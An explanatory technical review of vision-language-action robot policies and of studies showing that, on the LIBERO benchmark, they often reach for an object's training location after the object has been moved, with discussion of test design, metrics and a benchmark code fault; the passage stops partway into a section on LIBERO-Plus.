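# Robot policies that reach for an object's training location after the object has been moved

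## How vision-language-action policies are trained and tested

A vision-language-action policy, or VLA, is a program that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the butter and place it in the basket". Engineers train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person successfully steering the arm through a task. In the demonstrations of a given task, the object to pick up is often in nearly the same spot every time, called its training location. When someone moves the object and repeats the instruction, many VLAs still send the arm to the training location, where the gripper closes on whatever is there now, or on nothing. This behaviour went largely unnoticed at first because objects in the usual test are very close to their training locations.

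### Learning from demonstrations

The training method is imitation learning, in its plainest form behavioural cloning. A demonstration is a long series of pairs: what the robot's sensors registered at one moment, and what the person made the arm do next. Training adjusts the policy until its output at each recorded moment comes close to the person's action. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, write the objective in a form that simplifies to

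minimise over π the average of L(π(o, T), a)

Here π is the policy, o is everything the sensors have registered so far, T is the task, a is the person's action, and L is a penalty for the mismatch between the policy's output and that action. The average is over every moment of every demonstration of every task. The policy receives no reward and never tries anything out during training. The objective also has no term for the object, its position, or the person's reason for moving the arm left rather than right. Any internal rule that yields the recorded actions scores equally well on this objective.

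VLAs are usually built in three stages, which Li (2025) describes in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. They then train it on recordings from many kinds of robot, pooled in datasets such as Open X-Embodiment. Finally, they fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of demonstrations of the tasks the robot will have to perform. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 were all built from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters. OpenVLA, an open-source policy with 7 billion parameters, was built from another vision-language model, Prismatic.

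This route is appealing because a vision-language model can already locate a named object in a picture, an ability called visual grounding. A policy that inherits this ability should be able to find the butter wherever it is, so the demonstrations would only have to teach the arm movements. But *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which robot training weakened the original model's visual and semantic abilities.

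### From images and words to arm movements

Most of these policies receive two images at a time. One comes from a main camera, which stands apart from the robot and shows the whole scene, and the other comes from a wrist camera, which is mounted on the arm and shows what is close to the gripper. Some policies, including OpenVLA, use only the main camera.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave several policies black frames in place of camera images. With both cameras black, success fell to almost zero. With only the main camera black, leaving the wrist view, three policies still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks. So these policies need images, but on familiar tasks they can often succeed without the main camera, the only one that shows the whole table.

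An encoder cuts each image into patches (256 per camera in most of these models) and turns each patch into a vector. The words of the instruction also become vectors, as do the robot's joint readings in some policies. All these vectors pass through a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which can combine information from the words with information from the patches. The network then outputs an action. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a common set-up in which the action is seven numbers that drive a simulated Franka Panda arm. Six of the numbers move the hand, and the seventh opens or closes the gripper.

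Policies differ in how they produce these numbers. OpenVLA and π0-FAST predict discrete tokens one at a time, as a language model does, and a decoder converts the tokens into movements. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA, regresses the numbers directly. Flow-matching policies such as π0, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T have a separate action module that starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps (ten in π0 and π0.5) until they form a usable movement. The images and the instruction determine the direction of each step.

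Nearly all of these policies predict future actions in short runs called action chunks. The robot executes some or all of a chunk, and then the policy receives new images and predicts the next chunk. Zhang and colleagues used the settings below for six released policies. SmolVLA and TurboVLA are small models that run on cheap hardware.

| Policy | How it produces actions | Actions predicted per query | Actions executed before the next query |
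|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | regression | 8 | 8 |
| TurboVLA | single forward pass | 12 | 12 |
| SmolVLA | flow matching | 50 | 10 |
| π0-FAST | tokens, one after another | 10 | 5 |
| π0 | flow matching | 50 | 5 |
| π0.5 | flow matching | 10 | 5 |

Five actions cover a very small part of a reach, so a policy with these settings can change course many times on the way to an object. When the arm arrives at the wrong place, the policy could usually have corrected the movement at dozens of earlier points.

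### The LIBERO benchmark

Researchers compare VLAs mainly on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop and household tasks. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 preprints from March 2026 with LIBERO results. The tasks run in Robosuite, a manipulation simulator that uses the MuJoCo physics engine (*GIFT*, 2026).

Liu and colleagues built the benchmark for a different purpose. They wanted to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and loses access to the data of the earlier ones. Work on VLAs mostly ignores the sequence. It uses four groups of ten tasks, called suites, as an ordinary test of skill:

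- **LIBERO-Spatial.** Every task is to put a black bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, and the instruction picks one out by its location, for example "next to the ramekin".
- **LIBERO-Object.** Every task is to put a grocery item in a basket, and each task names a different item.
- **LIBERO-Goal.** All ten tasks share one layout of the same objects, and only the goal changes: turn on the stove, open the middle drawer, put the wine bottle on the rack. The first image looks the same whatever the task, so a policy has to use the instruction to some extent.
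- **LIBERO-Long.** These are longer tasks, typically with two parts to complete in succession.

Each task comes with 50 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the simulated arm with a 3D mouse. Some developers fine-tune a separate copy of their policy for each suite, as OpenVLA's did, and others train a single policy on all the suites. The standard test runs each task once from each of 50 start states that LIBERO supplies, which makes 500 episodes per suite. The simulator counts an episode as a success if a set of logical conditions, such as In(butter, basket), holds before time runs out. Zhang and colleagues allow 280 steps for an Object task, so π0.5, at five actions per query, can receive new images up to 56 times per episode.

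### How little the test scene changes

For the Object task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", the policy trains on 50 demonstrations. The test uses the same instruction, background, objects and condition for success. In *LIBERO-PRO*, a modified version of the benchmark that does move objects, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare the training and test setups component by component and find that only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small for a person to notice in the images.

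In LIBERO, the requested item's starting position varies by only a few centimetres. The LIBERO-Object task definitions place the item somewhere within a 5 by 5 cm square, but *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the 50 released start states and found that it shifts by at most 1.9 cm across them. The corresponding figure is typically about 3 cm in the Spatial and Goal suites and about 5 cm in the Long suite. Other benchmarks allow more variation. In three block tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots, each block can start anywhere in a 56 by 13 cm region.

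LIBERO-Object has a second regularity that is easy to miss when looking at one task at a time. Each scene holds six items that the robot could pick up, each in its own slot, but across the ten tasks the requested item is always in one of the same two slots. Five tasks put it at the centre of the scene, as Li describes, and the other five put it in the top right corner. The two slots are 22 cm apart, judging by the distance that Zhang and colleagues report for objects they moved from one to the other.

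So the demonstrations pair each of ten object names with one of two locations, and the pairing never changes. A policy could learn to associate "salad dressing" with a bottle of a certain shape and colour, or equally with a spot on the floor of the scene. A policy that had learned only whether each name goes with "centre" or "top right" could send the arm to the correct location in every episode of the suite.

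### What a high score leaves open

Scores on the standard test are now close to 100%. Fei and colleagues list 76.5% for the original OpenVLA, 94.2% for π0 and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. In September 2026, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* reported scores between 96.52% and 98.10% for six current models, including 97.88% for GR00T-N1.7. These scores alone do not prove that the policies can find the object named in the instruction.

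A high score on the standard test does not show whether a policy looks for the object or recalls its training location, as two hypothetical policies illustrate. The first looks, meaning that it computes its destination from where the salad dressing appears in the current image. The second recalls, meaning that it sends the arm to the spot that went with the words "salad dressing" in training and uses its cameras only for the last adjustments before the grasp. On the standard test, their destinations differ by less than 2 cm, which is within the normal variation of a grasp. Over about 30,000 reaches in the tests of Zhang and colleagues, the gripper closed at a median distance of 1.6 to 2.3 cm from the centre of the object, depending on the policy. Both hypothetical policies would therefore pick up the salad dressing and score above 95%.

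Jiang and colleagues drew new start states from LIBERO's own generator and ran 10,000 episodes per policy. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point for each of the three policies they tried, and by 0.14 points for π0.5. This rules out the suspicion that the policies had merely become tuned to the 50 published start states. More episodes of this kind would not show whether the policies look for objects or recall their training locations, because the new start states put the objects in the same small regions as the old ones.

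The same study shows that a small policy can score well without reading its instructions. The network had about 90 million parameters, tiny by the standards of the field, and received a task number in place of the instruction. It succeeded in 100.0% of Object episodes, 99.0% of Spatial, 98.8% of Goal and 92.4% of Long, within one percentage point of the best published result on the first three. These figures are somewhat flattering, because the network was tuned separately for each suite and only the best of several saved versions was reported. Liu and colleagues had found an early hint of this in the original benchmark paper, where embeddings of the full task descriptions worked no better than embeddings of task numbers.

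This result shows only that a policy can reach the top of the results table without understanding the instruction. The small network still received camera images. It may have used them to find the objects, or it may have associated each task number with a place. Its score is consistent with either.

A high score on LIBERO doesn't count against a policy, since one that scores 97% might locate every object it reaches for. Jiang and colleagues compare the benchmark to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answer key, though some of those who pass can drive well. Finding out whether a policy locates objects requires moving one, such as the salad dressing, to a place where it never appeared in the demonstrations and recording where the arm goes. The new place must be far enough away that a small correction at the end of the reach won't cover the distance.

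## What counts as reaching for the training place

A policy reaches for the training place when the requested object is elsewhere within the arm's range, but the arm makes a complete reach to the object's training location and closes the gripper there. The gripper may pick up another object or nothing.

Episodes with a moved object also fail in other ways. Suppose someone has moved the salad dressing 25 cm to the left. The arm may go to the bottle's new place but fumble the grasp, or pick the bottle up and drop it outside the basket. It may also wander without finishing any recognisable movement, or cleanly grasp a distractor, such as a ketchup bottle that stands at neither the old place nor the new one. A benchmark that records only success scores all these episodes zero, just as it does when the gripper closes at the training place.

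In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified such cases from videos of π0.5. An annotator compared each episode with the original task's behaviour, with what the changed task required, and with the other demonstrated tasks. The label "retrieval-like" covers episodes that match a familiar behaviour or join parts of several, while "collapse" covers episodes without any coherent movement of this kind. "Retrieval-like" describes only the match, not the mechanism behind it. It also includes behaviour other than reaching for the training place, such as putting the bowl on the cabinet, as in the demonstrations, when the instruction asks for the plate. The share of retrieval-like episodes is therefore not the rate of reaching for the training place.

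### Swapping, moving or removing the object

The Position test of LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of objects and leaves the instruction unchanged. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that each of the benchmark's released files exchanges the starting region of one object in the task with that of an object from a fixed list, and that two to four objects change places. The distance depends on the pair and can't be adjusted. According to Zhang and colleagues, the requested item in the ten Object tasks moves at least 17.9 cm (alphabet soup) and at most 38.2 cm (ketchup).

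Swapping the target with another object makes the error easy to see, because the robot ends up holding the wrong item. The scene also keeps its overall arrangement, so an unfamiliar layout is less likely to have caused the failure. But another object now stands at the training place, and the arm might be reaching for that object rather than for the place. Using several tasks weakens this objection. For example, butter takes the alphabet soup's place in one Object task and is the requested item in another. A swap also doesn't show whether the instruction or the scene's appearance sent the arm to the old place, since both were paired with that place in training.

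If the experimenter moves the object to an empty place and leaves its training place vacant, a gripper that closes at the training place cannot have been attracted by another object standing there. The experimenter can also choose how far to move the object. Zhang and colleagues moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle of LIBERO-Goal to six new places each, between 12.9 and 47.5 cm away, and ran ten episodes per place. The drawback is that the picture is less familiar, because it has a gap where an object always stood during training.

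The changed task must also remain solvable, because failing an impossible task is not evidence about the policy. LIBERO-PRO has a second, less used position test that shifts the requested item of each Object task by 7, 14, 21, 28 or 35 cm along one of two axes. Singh and Kanjilal found that a 35 cm shift along one axis puts the item beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. Along the other axis, the basket ends up off the table in four tasks at 35 cm and in one task at 28 cm.

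Removing the object tests only whether the policy will reach without seeing it. Zhou and colleagues observed the gripper closing on air where the salad dressing used to be, so the movement evidently doesn't require the bottle to be in view. But with the bottle gone, the task has no correct response. The demonstrations contain only successful grasps, so the policy has no example of searching or staying still, and the old spot may be its best remaining guess. Removal therefore can't show that the arm would still reach for the old spot if the bottle were visible elsewhere.

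### Where the gripper first closes

Zhang and colleagues record the arm's destination directly. They find the first close, which is the first moment in an episode when the gripper command changes from open to closed, and credit it to the object or fixture nearest the gripper. The episode counts as a reach if that is the requested object, and the reach rate is the share of episodes that count as reaches. For tasks without a grasp, such as opening a drawer or pushing a plate, they use the first contact instead.

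By this measure, a fumbled grasp at the right object still counts as a reach, and so does a good grasp followed by a failed placement. The measure doesn't account for how smooth the movement was, so it can't separate a coherent reach from a confused one that happens to end near an object. It also always credits an object, even when the gripper closes on air. After a short move, the object nearest to the vacated training place could be the requested one, and the episode would wrongly count as a reach. Such errors are probably rare, because the gripper was more than 15 cm from the centre of the credited object in only 71 of 30,147 reaches. This check can't rule them out for the shortest moves, of 12.9 and 14.5 cm, because those are shorter than 15 cm.

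Recording only where the gripper first closes also leaves out later attempts. With the bowl 22.5 cm from its training place, π0.5 first closed the gripper on the bowl in two of ten episodes but completed the task in five. So in at least three episodes, the gripper first closed elsewhere and the robot still got the bowl to its goal. Chen and colleagues judge success by the state at the end of an episode, so their success rates don't measure where the robot reached either.

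Swaps are also hard to interpret in the Object suite, where the requested item is always in one of two slots during training. In five of the ten swapped tasks, the requested item moves to the other slot, which is the training place of other tasks' items. If the policy is told to pick up the butter and grasps it there, it may have located the butter, or it may have reached for a familiar spot that happened to hold it.

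Zhang and colleagues therefore report two counts, a looser one that includes these closes as reaches and a conservative one that doesn't. In one set of 200 episodes over five tasks, π0.5 had 42 reaches by the looser count and 28 by the conservative one. Two of the five tasks can't contribute to the conservative count, but their 80 episodes stay in the total, so that count can't exceed 120 out of 200. For the full suite of ten tasks, the conservative rate leaves the affected tasks out of the total as well, and π0.5's reach rate is 22.0% by the looser criterion and 14.0% by the conservative one.

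Such accidental hits occur. In one experiment on π0, the same researchers blocked the instruction from affecting the image vectors. The gripper then closed first in the other slot in 72 of 200 episodes, and in 31 of those the requested item happened to be there.

The conservative criterion probably discards some real reaches too. In the five affected tasks, π0.5 first closed on the cream cheese in all 50 episodes, on the butter in 25, and on the BBQ sauce, tomato sauce and milk in none. A general pull toward the other slot would not explain such large differences between items.

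### High reach and no success in the Spatial suite

Task success alone can point to the wrong part of the task. On the Spatial suite under LIBERO-PRO's Position test, SmolVLA first closed on the requested bowl in 88.8% of 500 episodes and completed the task in none. Someone who saw only the success score might conclude that the arm never went to the bowl. Zhang and colleagues found a gap for all six policies:

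| Policy | Reach rate, Spatial | Task success, Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 85.4% | 27.6% |
| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 0.0% |
| TurboVLA | 71.2% | 16.2% |
| π0-FAST | 90.0% | 29.0% |
| π0 | 90.0% | 8.4% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 45.2% |

The Position test does not always move the object that the robot has to pick up, so these reach rates don't mean that the policies can find moved bowls. According to Chen and colleagues, the swap may exchange objects or destinations, and the destination in every Spatial task is the plate. None of these papers lists which objects move in each Spatial task, so the best evidence is indirect.

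The results for individual tasks suggest that the object that moved was mostly the plate. SmolVLA first closed on the bowl in every episode of eight tasks and in 84% of episodes of a ninth. Yet it never first closed on the requested item in the Object suite's swaps, and it did so in only 1 of 180 episodes when the Goal objects moved to empty places. A policy that so rarely reached moved objects is unlikely to have found nearly every moved bowl, so the bowl probably stayed at or near its training place in those nine tasks. The bowl itself probably moved in the tenth task, which asks for the bowl on the cookie box. SmolVLA reached it in 4% of episodes there, and the other five policies never did.

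If the plate did move, SmolVLA may be making the same error at a later stage, by carrying the bowl to the plate's old place. The location of the gripper's first close can't confirm this, because it shows only where the grasp happened. The layouts may also explain some of the zero success rates. In two Spatial tasks, π0.5 first closed on the bowl in all 50 episodes, but none of the ten methods in the comparison ever completed the task.

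The reach rate can therefore mislead as well, because a reach is evidence that a policy found a moved object only if the object moved. SmolVLA's reach rate averages 37.9% over the Object, Goal and Spatial suites. More than three quarters of that average comes from Spatial, where the bowl probably stayed put in most tasks, and none comes from Object. The average probably overstates how well SmolVLA finds moved objects.

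### Following a 10 cm shift to the wrong object

Chen and colleagues tested whether π0.5 reaches for the "training place" in the literal sense, closing the gripper at the same coordinates whatever stands there. They used LIBERO-Object and left the instructions unchanged. When they shifted the requested item by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 episodes. The shift was several times the item's usual variation in position, so replaying the usual movement would have missed it. When they instead swapped the item with another object, π0.5 kept to its original behaviour in 25 of 30 episodes and carried out the changed task in only 3.

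They then combined the two changes by swapping the requested item with another object and moving this substitute 10 cm from the requested item's original position. In all nine episodes, the arm followed the substitute to its new position and picked it up, although the instruction named the requested item.

These nine episodes count as reaching for the training place even though the gripper closed 10 cm from it. The instruction didn't call for the object the arm took, and that object differed from the other wrong objects in the scene in being near the old slot. For π0.5, then, the training place is a region rather than a point. The arm moves toward the region, and local tracking (small visual corrections near the gripper) guides it to an object there. All nine episodes fit this pattern, though they are a small sample from one policy.

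The nine episodes also affect how to interpret the 25 episodes in which the arm followed the requested item. A policy that heads for the old slot and then tracks a nearby object would follow a 10 cm shift just as well as one that located the named item. A shift of this size can rule out a policy that moves to fixed coordinates, but it is too small to show that the policy found the object by name.

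The behaviour is often called a "memorised trajectory", but the term is only loosely accurate. Zhou and colleagues write of rote memorisation of action sequences, and Singh and Kanjilal of replayed trajectories. Literal replay would mean the same motor commands whatever the cameras register. The nine probes rule that out for π0.5, and the near-zero success of policies with both cameras black already counted against it more generally. Chen and colleagues describe a looser process in which the instruction selects a familiar family of movements and visual feedback adjusts the one the arm carries out. On that account, the approximate destination comes from training, while the exact path and the point where the gripper closes still depend on the current images.

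## The 2025 tests with moved, replaced and missing objects

Two benchmarks from 2024 already varied object positions, but their results don't show whether the arm returned to an old position. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) tested five manipulation policies on 20 simulated tasks under 14 kinds of change, such as a different table colour or camera angle, and success fell by 30 to 50%. Object position varied by default in both the demonstrations and the tests, rather than as one of the 14 changes, so the objects had no single training position for the arm to return to.

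Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *VLATest*, placed objects at random in 1,000 simulated scenes for each of four tasks. Seven VLAs, including OpenVLA, succeeded in an average of 12.8% of scenes at picking up an object. (The paper's text gives 12.4%, which doesn't match the seven individual scores.) The averages were 6.0% for moving one object near another, 1.2% for putting one on top of another and 0.5% for putting one inside another. Wang and colleagues also counted grasps of the right object, but that count doesn't show where the failed grasps ended. With nothing else on the table, the seven policies grasped the object in only 199 of 700 pick-up attempts, so many failures didn't involve choosing between objects. The policies had learned from large, mixed collections of recordings, so there was again no single training location to compare the grasps with.

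In 2025, researchers began moving objects in tests of policies fine-tuned on LIBERO, where each object name has a known training place.

### Wrong names that lead to the right place

Li called the behaviour "spatial overfitting" in May 2025, meaning that a policy associates an object's name with the spot where the object stood in the demonstrations. The main evidence comes from two changes to the Object suite, which Li tried on π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA. UniVLA is a VLA whose developers trained the vision-language part and the action part separately. Li ran each of the suite's ten tasks ten times, so every score covers 100 episodes.

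The first test kept the scenes unchanged but used only two instructions across the ten tasks. In the five tasks with the target item at the centre of the scene, the policy received "pick up the cream cheese", whatever the target was. In the five with the target in the top right corner, it received "pick up the alphabet soup". An episode still counted as a success only if the task's original target ended up in the basket. The instruction named that target in two of the ten tasks, so a policy that always fetched the named object would have scored about 20%.

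| Policy | Two instructions, usual scenes | Usual instructions, item moved off both training places |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 86% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 99% | 0% |
| UniVLA | 90% | 0% |

π0-FAST, the lowest scorer, must have succeeded in at least 66 of the 80 episodes with a wrong name. Li notes that the cream cheese and the soup were still somewhere in the scene.

So a wrong name did little harm as long as it belonged to the right slot. The policy may have used the name to decide which slot to go to. Or it may have ignored the words and recognised the task from its assortment of items, which differs for each Object task. For π0, another of Li's results counts against the second explanation. When Li replaced every word of the instruction with a space, π0's success on the Object suite dropped from 98% to 28%, so it needed some instruction, even if that instruction could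 name the wrong item. This control covers only π0, so either explanation could account for the other three policies' high scores.

In the second test, Li kept the correct instructions and moved the requested item to a place other than the centre or the top right corner. All four policies scored zero. Li reports that the arm still went to the item's original location, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket. These movements were well formed, so the unfamiliar scene had not simply made the policy move the arm erratically. However, Li does not report how many of the 400 episodes went this way, and an arm that wandered would also have scored zero.

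In a third case, set in the scene of the Goal suite, Li put a carton of orange juice at the wine bottle's training location and moved the bottle to where π0 had learned to grasp the cream cheese. Li then steered π0 with internal states and word embeddings recorded from the task "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet". The arm went to the bottle's old location and took the orange juice. The bottle was well within reach, and π0 had already learned to grasp an object at its new location, so neither distance nor an unfamiliar arm movement can explain why the arm didn't take it.

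Li built four tasks of this kind, and π0 completed 85% of the episodes. To succeed, the arm had to take the substitute while the steering signal referred to the original object, so a high success rate means that the arm kept returning to the old place. The result is limited because π0 was working from blended internal states rather than an ordinary instruction.

### OpenVLA with one object on an empty floor

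In Li's tests another object always stood at the old place, and it might have attracted the gripper. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?*, removed that possibility. They took the official OpenVLA checkpoint for the Object suite (a checkpoint is a saved, trained version of a policy) and ran three sets of trials, ten per task and position:

- They swapped the requested item with each of the five other items in turn.
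- They cleared away the other items and put the requested one in each of the six usual slots.
- With the floor still clear, they put it at four new positions.

OpenVLA succeeded only in Pang and colleagues' slots 0 and 1. These are 22 cm apart by their published coordinates, which matches the spacing of the suite's two training slots. It never succeeded in the other four slots or at any of the new positions, although the centres of one new position and slot 1 are only 7 cm apart. π0.5, however, followed most items that Chen and colleagues shifted by 10 cm.

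Removing the other items barely changed the scores. When the only item on the floor stood away from both trained slots, the arm still went to one of those slots and the gripper closed on empty space. OpenVLA's error therefore doesn't depend on another object standing at the training location, or on the requested object being out of sight, since the item was in plain view throughout.

Even in slots 0 and 1, success never exceeded 50%. Pang and colleagues explain this using individual episodes of the tomato sauce and milk tasks. As soon as an episode began, the arm headed straight for one of the two trained slots, without searching or correcting its course. The slot varied from episode to episode, apparently at random. If the item was there, the robot picked it up and finished the task. If this explanation is right, the policy can succeed at most about half the time when the item is in a trained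 slot, and never when it is anywhere else.

This checkpoint can't normally choose between the slots at random, though. It would then fail about half of the standard test, and Zhou and colleagues measured 99% on that test with the official OpenVLA checkpoint for the suite. Something in the instruction or the scene must normally determine which slot the arm goes to, and Pang and colleagues' set-up probably disrupted it. They reset the simulator before each trial instead of loading LIBERO's stored start states, which slightly changes the positions of the objects, the basket and the gripper. But Jiang and colleagues found that newly generated start states lowered three policies' scores by less than one percentage point, so OpenVLA would have to be unusually sensitive for this to be the cause.

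It is also suspicious that no score exceeded 50%. An arm that chose between the two slots with even odds, and always succeeded when it chose correctly, would succeed in more than five of ten trials about 38% of the time. Across ten tasks and two slots, at least one score above 50% would be almost certain. Either the true success rate was well below half, or the trials were not independent. A firmer finding is that OpenVLA never got an item into the basket when the item was outside the two trained slots.

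*Eva-VLA* (2025) also tested OpenVLA, by searching a simulator for the physical changes that would reduce its performance most. Changes to the objects raised its failure rate on long tasks to as much as 97.8%. That figure is a worst case by design, and it doesn't show where the arm went.

### LIBERO-PRO

In October 2025, Zhou and colleagues extended such tests to all four LIBERO suites. LIBERO-PRO changes one aspect of a task at a time:

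- **Object.** The objects get a different colour, texture or size.
- **Position.** Objects exchange places.
- **Instruction.** A paraphrase replaces the original wording.
- **Task.** The robot has to handle a different object or perform a different action, from among those in the training data.
- **Environment.** The background or the lighting changes.

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA with four official checkpoints, one per suite, and π0 and π0.5 with a single checkpoint each. They ran every task for 50 episodes, or 500 per suite for each kind of change. The table shows success on the standard test before the arrow and on the position test after it.

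| Suite | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98% → 0% | 97% → 0% | 98% → 20% |
| Object | 99% → 0% | 98% → 2% | 98% → 17% |
| Goal | 98% → 0% | 92% → 0% | 97% → 38% |
| Long | 93% → 0% | 82% → 0% | 93% → 8% |

The paper lists π0's average success rate on the Object suite as zero, but it should be 2%, because π0 succeeded in 10% of the episodes with the cream cheese and 10% of those with the salad dressing.

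Changing the objects' appearance reduced success much less, and the average stayed between 79% and 98%, depending on the policy and the suite. A policy that has learned locations should do well on this test, because a bowl of a different colour in the usual spot needs the same arm movement.

A score of zero does not prove that the arm went to the training location, since OpenVLA also scored zero on the Object suite when only the environment changed and the objects stayed in their training positions. For the position test, Zhou and colleagues describe the arm moving toward the original location but don't report how often it did. Zhang and colleagues later recorded where the gripper closed after these swaps, and in five models it almost always closed at the training location.

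π0.5's partial success was concentrated in a few tasks. Its 38% on the Goal suite comes from four tasks with scores between 88% and 98% and six tasks at zero. On Spatial, it scored 98% and 90% on two tasks and no more than 12% on any other. This suggests that π0.5 succeeded when a new layout happened to suit it, because a moderately reliable ability to locate moved objects should produce more even scores. On Spatial, for instance, the swap probably left the bowl in place in most tasks and moved the plate.

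On the Object suite, π0.5 succeeded in 100% of episodes with the BBQ sauce, 54% with the butter, 20% with the ketchup and none with the other seven items. The swap moves both the BBQ sauce and the butter to the other trained slot, so their 77 successes, out of 87 in total, may be accidental. The ten successes with the ketchup are the clearest sign that π0.5 sometimes found an item in a place it had never reached for.

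Even these scores by item are uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 on the same swaps, it always reached the cream cheese and never the BBQ sauce, while Zhou and colleagues found the reverse. Their results for butter agree closely. The two groups may have used different checkpoints or scene files, or one may have mislabelled a row. In both sets of results, the swap had moved the item with the perfect score to the other trained slot.

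### Replaced and missing salad dressing

Zhou and colleagues also removed the salad dressing from the task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced it with a similar-looking bottle from outside the training set, the robot picked up the bottle and completed the task. When they replaced it with alphabet soup and kept the instruction, the robot grasped the soup. When they left the place empty, the arm made the same movement and the gripper closed on air.

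These are illustrated examples, and the paper gives no rates for them. In the first version of the paper, the removal appears only in an opening illustration. A later version describes it in the text, but the caption of the figure cited there is about replacing the salad dressing with soup. The first version attributes the policy's behavior after the replacement to rote recall of trajectories. The later one suggests that the model infers the intended action from the whole scene and then replays a familiar trajectory, which would make the instruction less important. The main position results are the same in both versions.

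*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) comes closer to measuring how often policies grasp a replacement object. In its experiment, the robot was shown one of four objects (ketchup, mustard, a bag of coffee or a bottle of olive oil) and asked for either that object or one of the other three. Each pairing of object shown and object requested ran 20 times. When the requested object was absent, the policies still picked up the one in front of them in most pairings, often more than 75% of the time. This supports what Zhou and colleagues saw with the soup, since a policy that is already at an object will usually grasp it, regardless of the instruction. But there was always an object to grasp, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an arm reaches for an empty location.

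*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines a "grasp hallucination" as the gripper closing in free space without touching the target. A grasp that touches the object and slips does not count. If the closed gripper then moves toward the destination empty, that is a "transport hallucination". Researchers could use both labels to score tests in which the object has been removed. The labels also apply when the object is present, so how often these errors occur in ordinary episodes is a separate question.

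Even a measured rate would be hard to interpret, because some policies start moving whatever the instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (October 2026) covers six checkpoints on the Goal suite, with instructions that were empty, nonsensical or impossible to carry out. It reports that two GR00T checkpoints moved even when the task was impossible. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the six. An arm that reaches for a missing bottle may also be moving regardless of the instruction, so Pang and colleagues' trials with a single visible item are better evidence about whether policies reach for training locations.

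### Changed instructions that never reached the policy

Chen and colleagues describe in an appendix a fault in LIBERO-PRO's released code that makes some of the benchmark's published scores unreliable. LIBERO defines each task in a text file that lists the objects, their starting regions, the goal and the instruction. For the instruction and task tests, LIBERO-PRO writes the changed instruction into the file's language field. But the evaluation code took the instruction from the file's name, which still contained the original wording. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the problem.

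In the task test, this made it almost impossible to succeed. If the original task asked for the salad dressing and the changed one asked for the ketchup, the policy received the words "salad dressing", but the simulator counted a success only if the ketchup landed in the basket. A policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have scored zero. In the paraphrase test, the fault made the test no harder than the standard one, because the policy received the familiar wording.

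Chen and colleagues made the code read the language field and retested π0.5, with 500 episodes per score. The table compares their results with the scores Zhou and colleagues published.

| Suite | Changed task, published | Changed task, corrected | Paraphrase, published | Paraphrase, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1% | 53.0% | 97% | 98.0% |
| Object | 1% | 11.0% | 96% | 99.0% |
| Goal | 0% | 21.2% | 97% | 94.6% |
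| Long | 1% | 17.0% | 93% | 90.8% |

The finding that π0.5 copes with paraphrases still stands, but its reported near-total failure on changed tasks was wrong for at least the Spatial suite, where it completed about half of them once it received the right instruction. The low score on the Object suite appears to be a real failure, because a script by Chen and colleagues that read the target from the instruction and used the simulator's exact object positions completed 90 of 100 episodes of the same tasks. The published scores of zero for OpenVLA and π0 on changed tasks need the same correction before anyone relies on them, as does any other result for changed tasks or paraphrases that came from the uncorrected code.

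The fault may affect one more finding. Zhou and colleagues report that the robot carried out the salad dressing task even when the instruction was a string such as "xxx". If they delivered these strings through the same code, the policy was still receiving the original instruction. Li found that π0 mostly failed when spaces replaced the words, which is a reason to be cautious about Zhou's finding.

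The faulty loader doesn't affect the position scores, because a swap keeps the original instruction, so the wording taken from the file's name is still correct. When Chen and colleagues repeated the swaps with π0.5, their scores came within four percentage points of the published ones on the Object, Goal and Long suites. On Spatial they measured 46.6%, compared with the published 20%, and the faulty loader can't account for that difference.

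## Why LIBERO-Plus reports milder failures than LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO both appeared in October 2025 and test policies on LIBERO scenes with moved objects, but the LIBERO-Plus results look far less severe. π0 completed 0.2% of Object episodes when Zhang and colleagues ran LIBERO-PRO's swaps, while Fei and colleagues report that it completed 76.2% of the Object tasks in LIBERO-Plus's layout test. The two results are compatible because many layout tasks leave the requested object in its training place and many others probably move it only a short way.

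### How Fei and colleagues built the layout test

LIBERO-Plus covers seven kinds of change: the object layout, the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and image noise. Fei and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. They started from LIBERO's 40 tasks and generated 500 variants per suite for each kind of change, or 14,000 in all. They then ran several existing policies on these variants, discarded those that all or most of the policies solved, and balanced the rest across finer subtypes. The final benchmark has 10,030 tasks, of which 1,525 test the layout.

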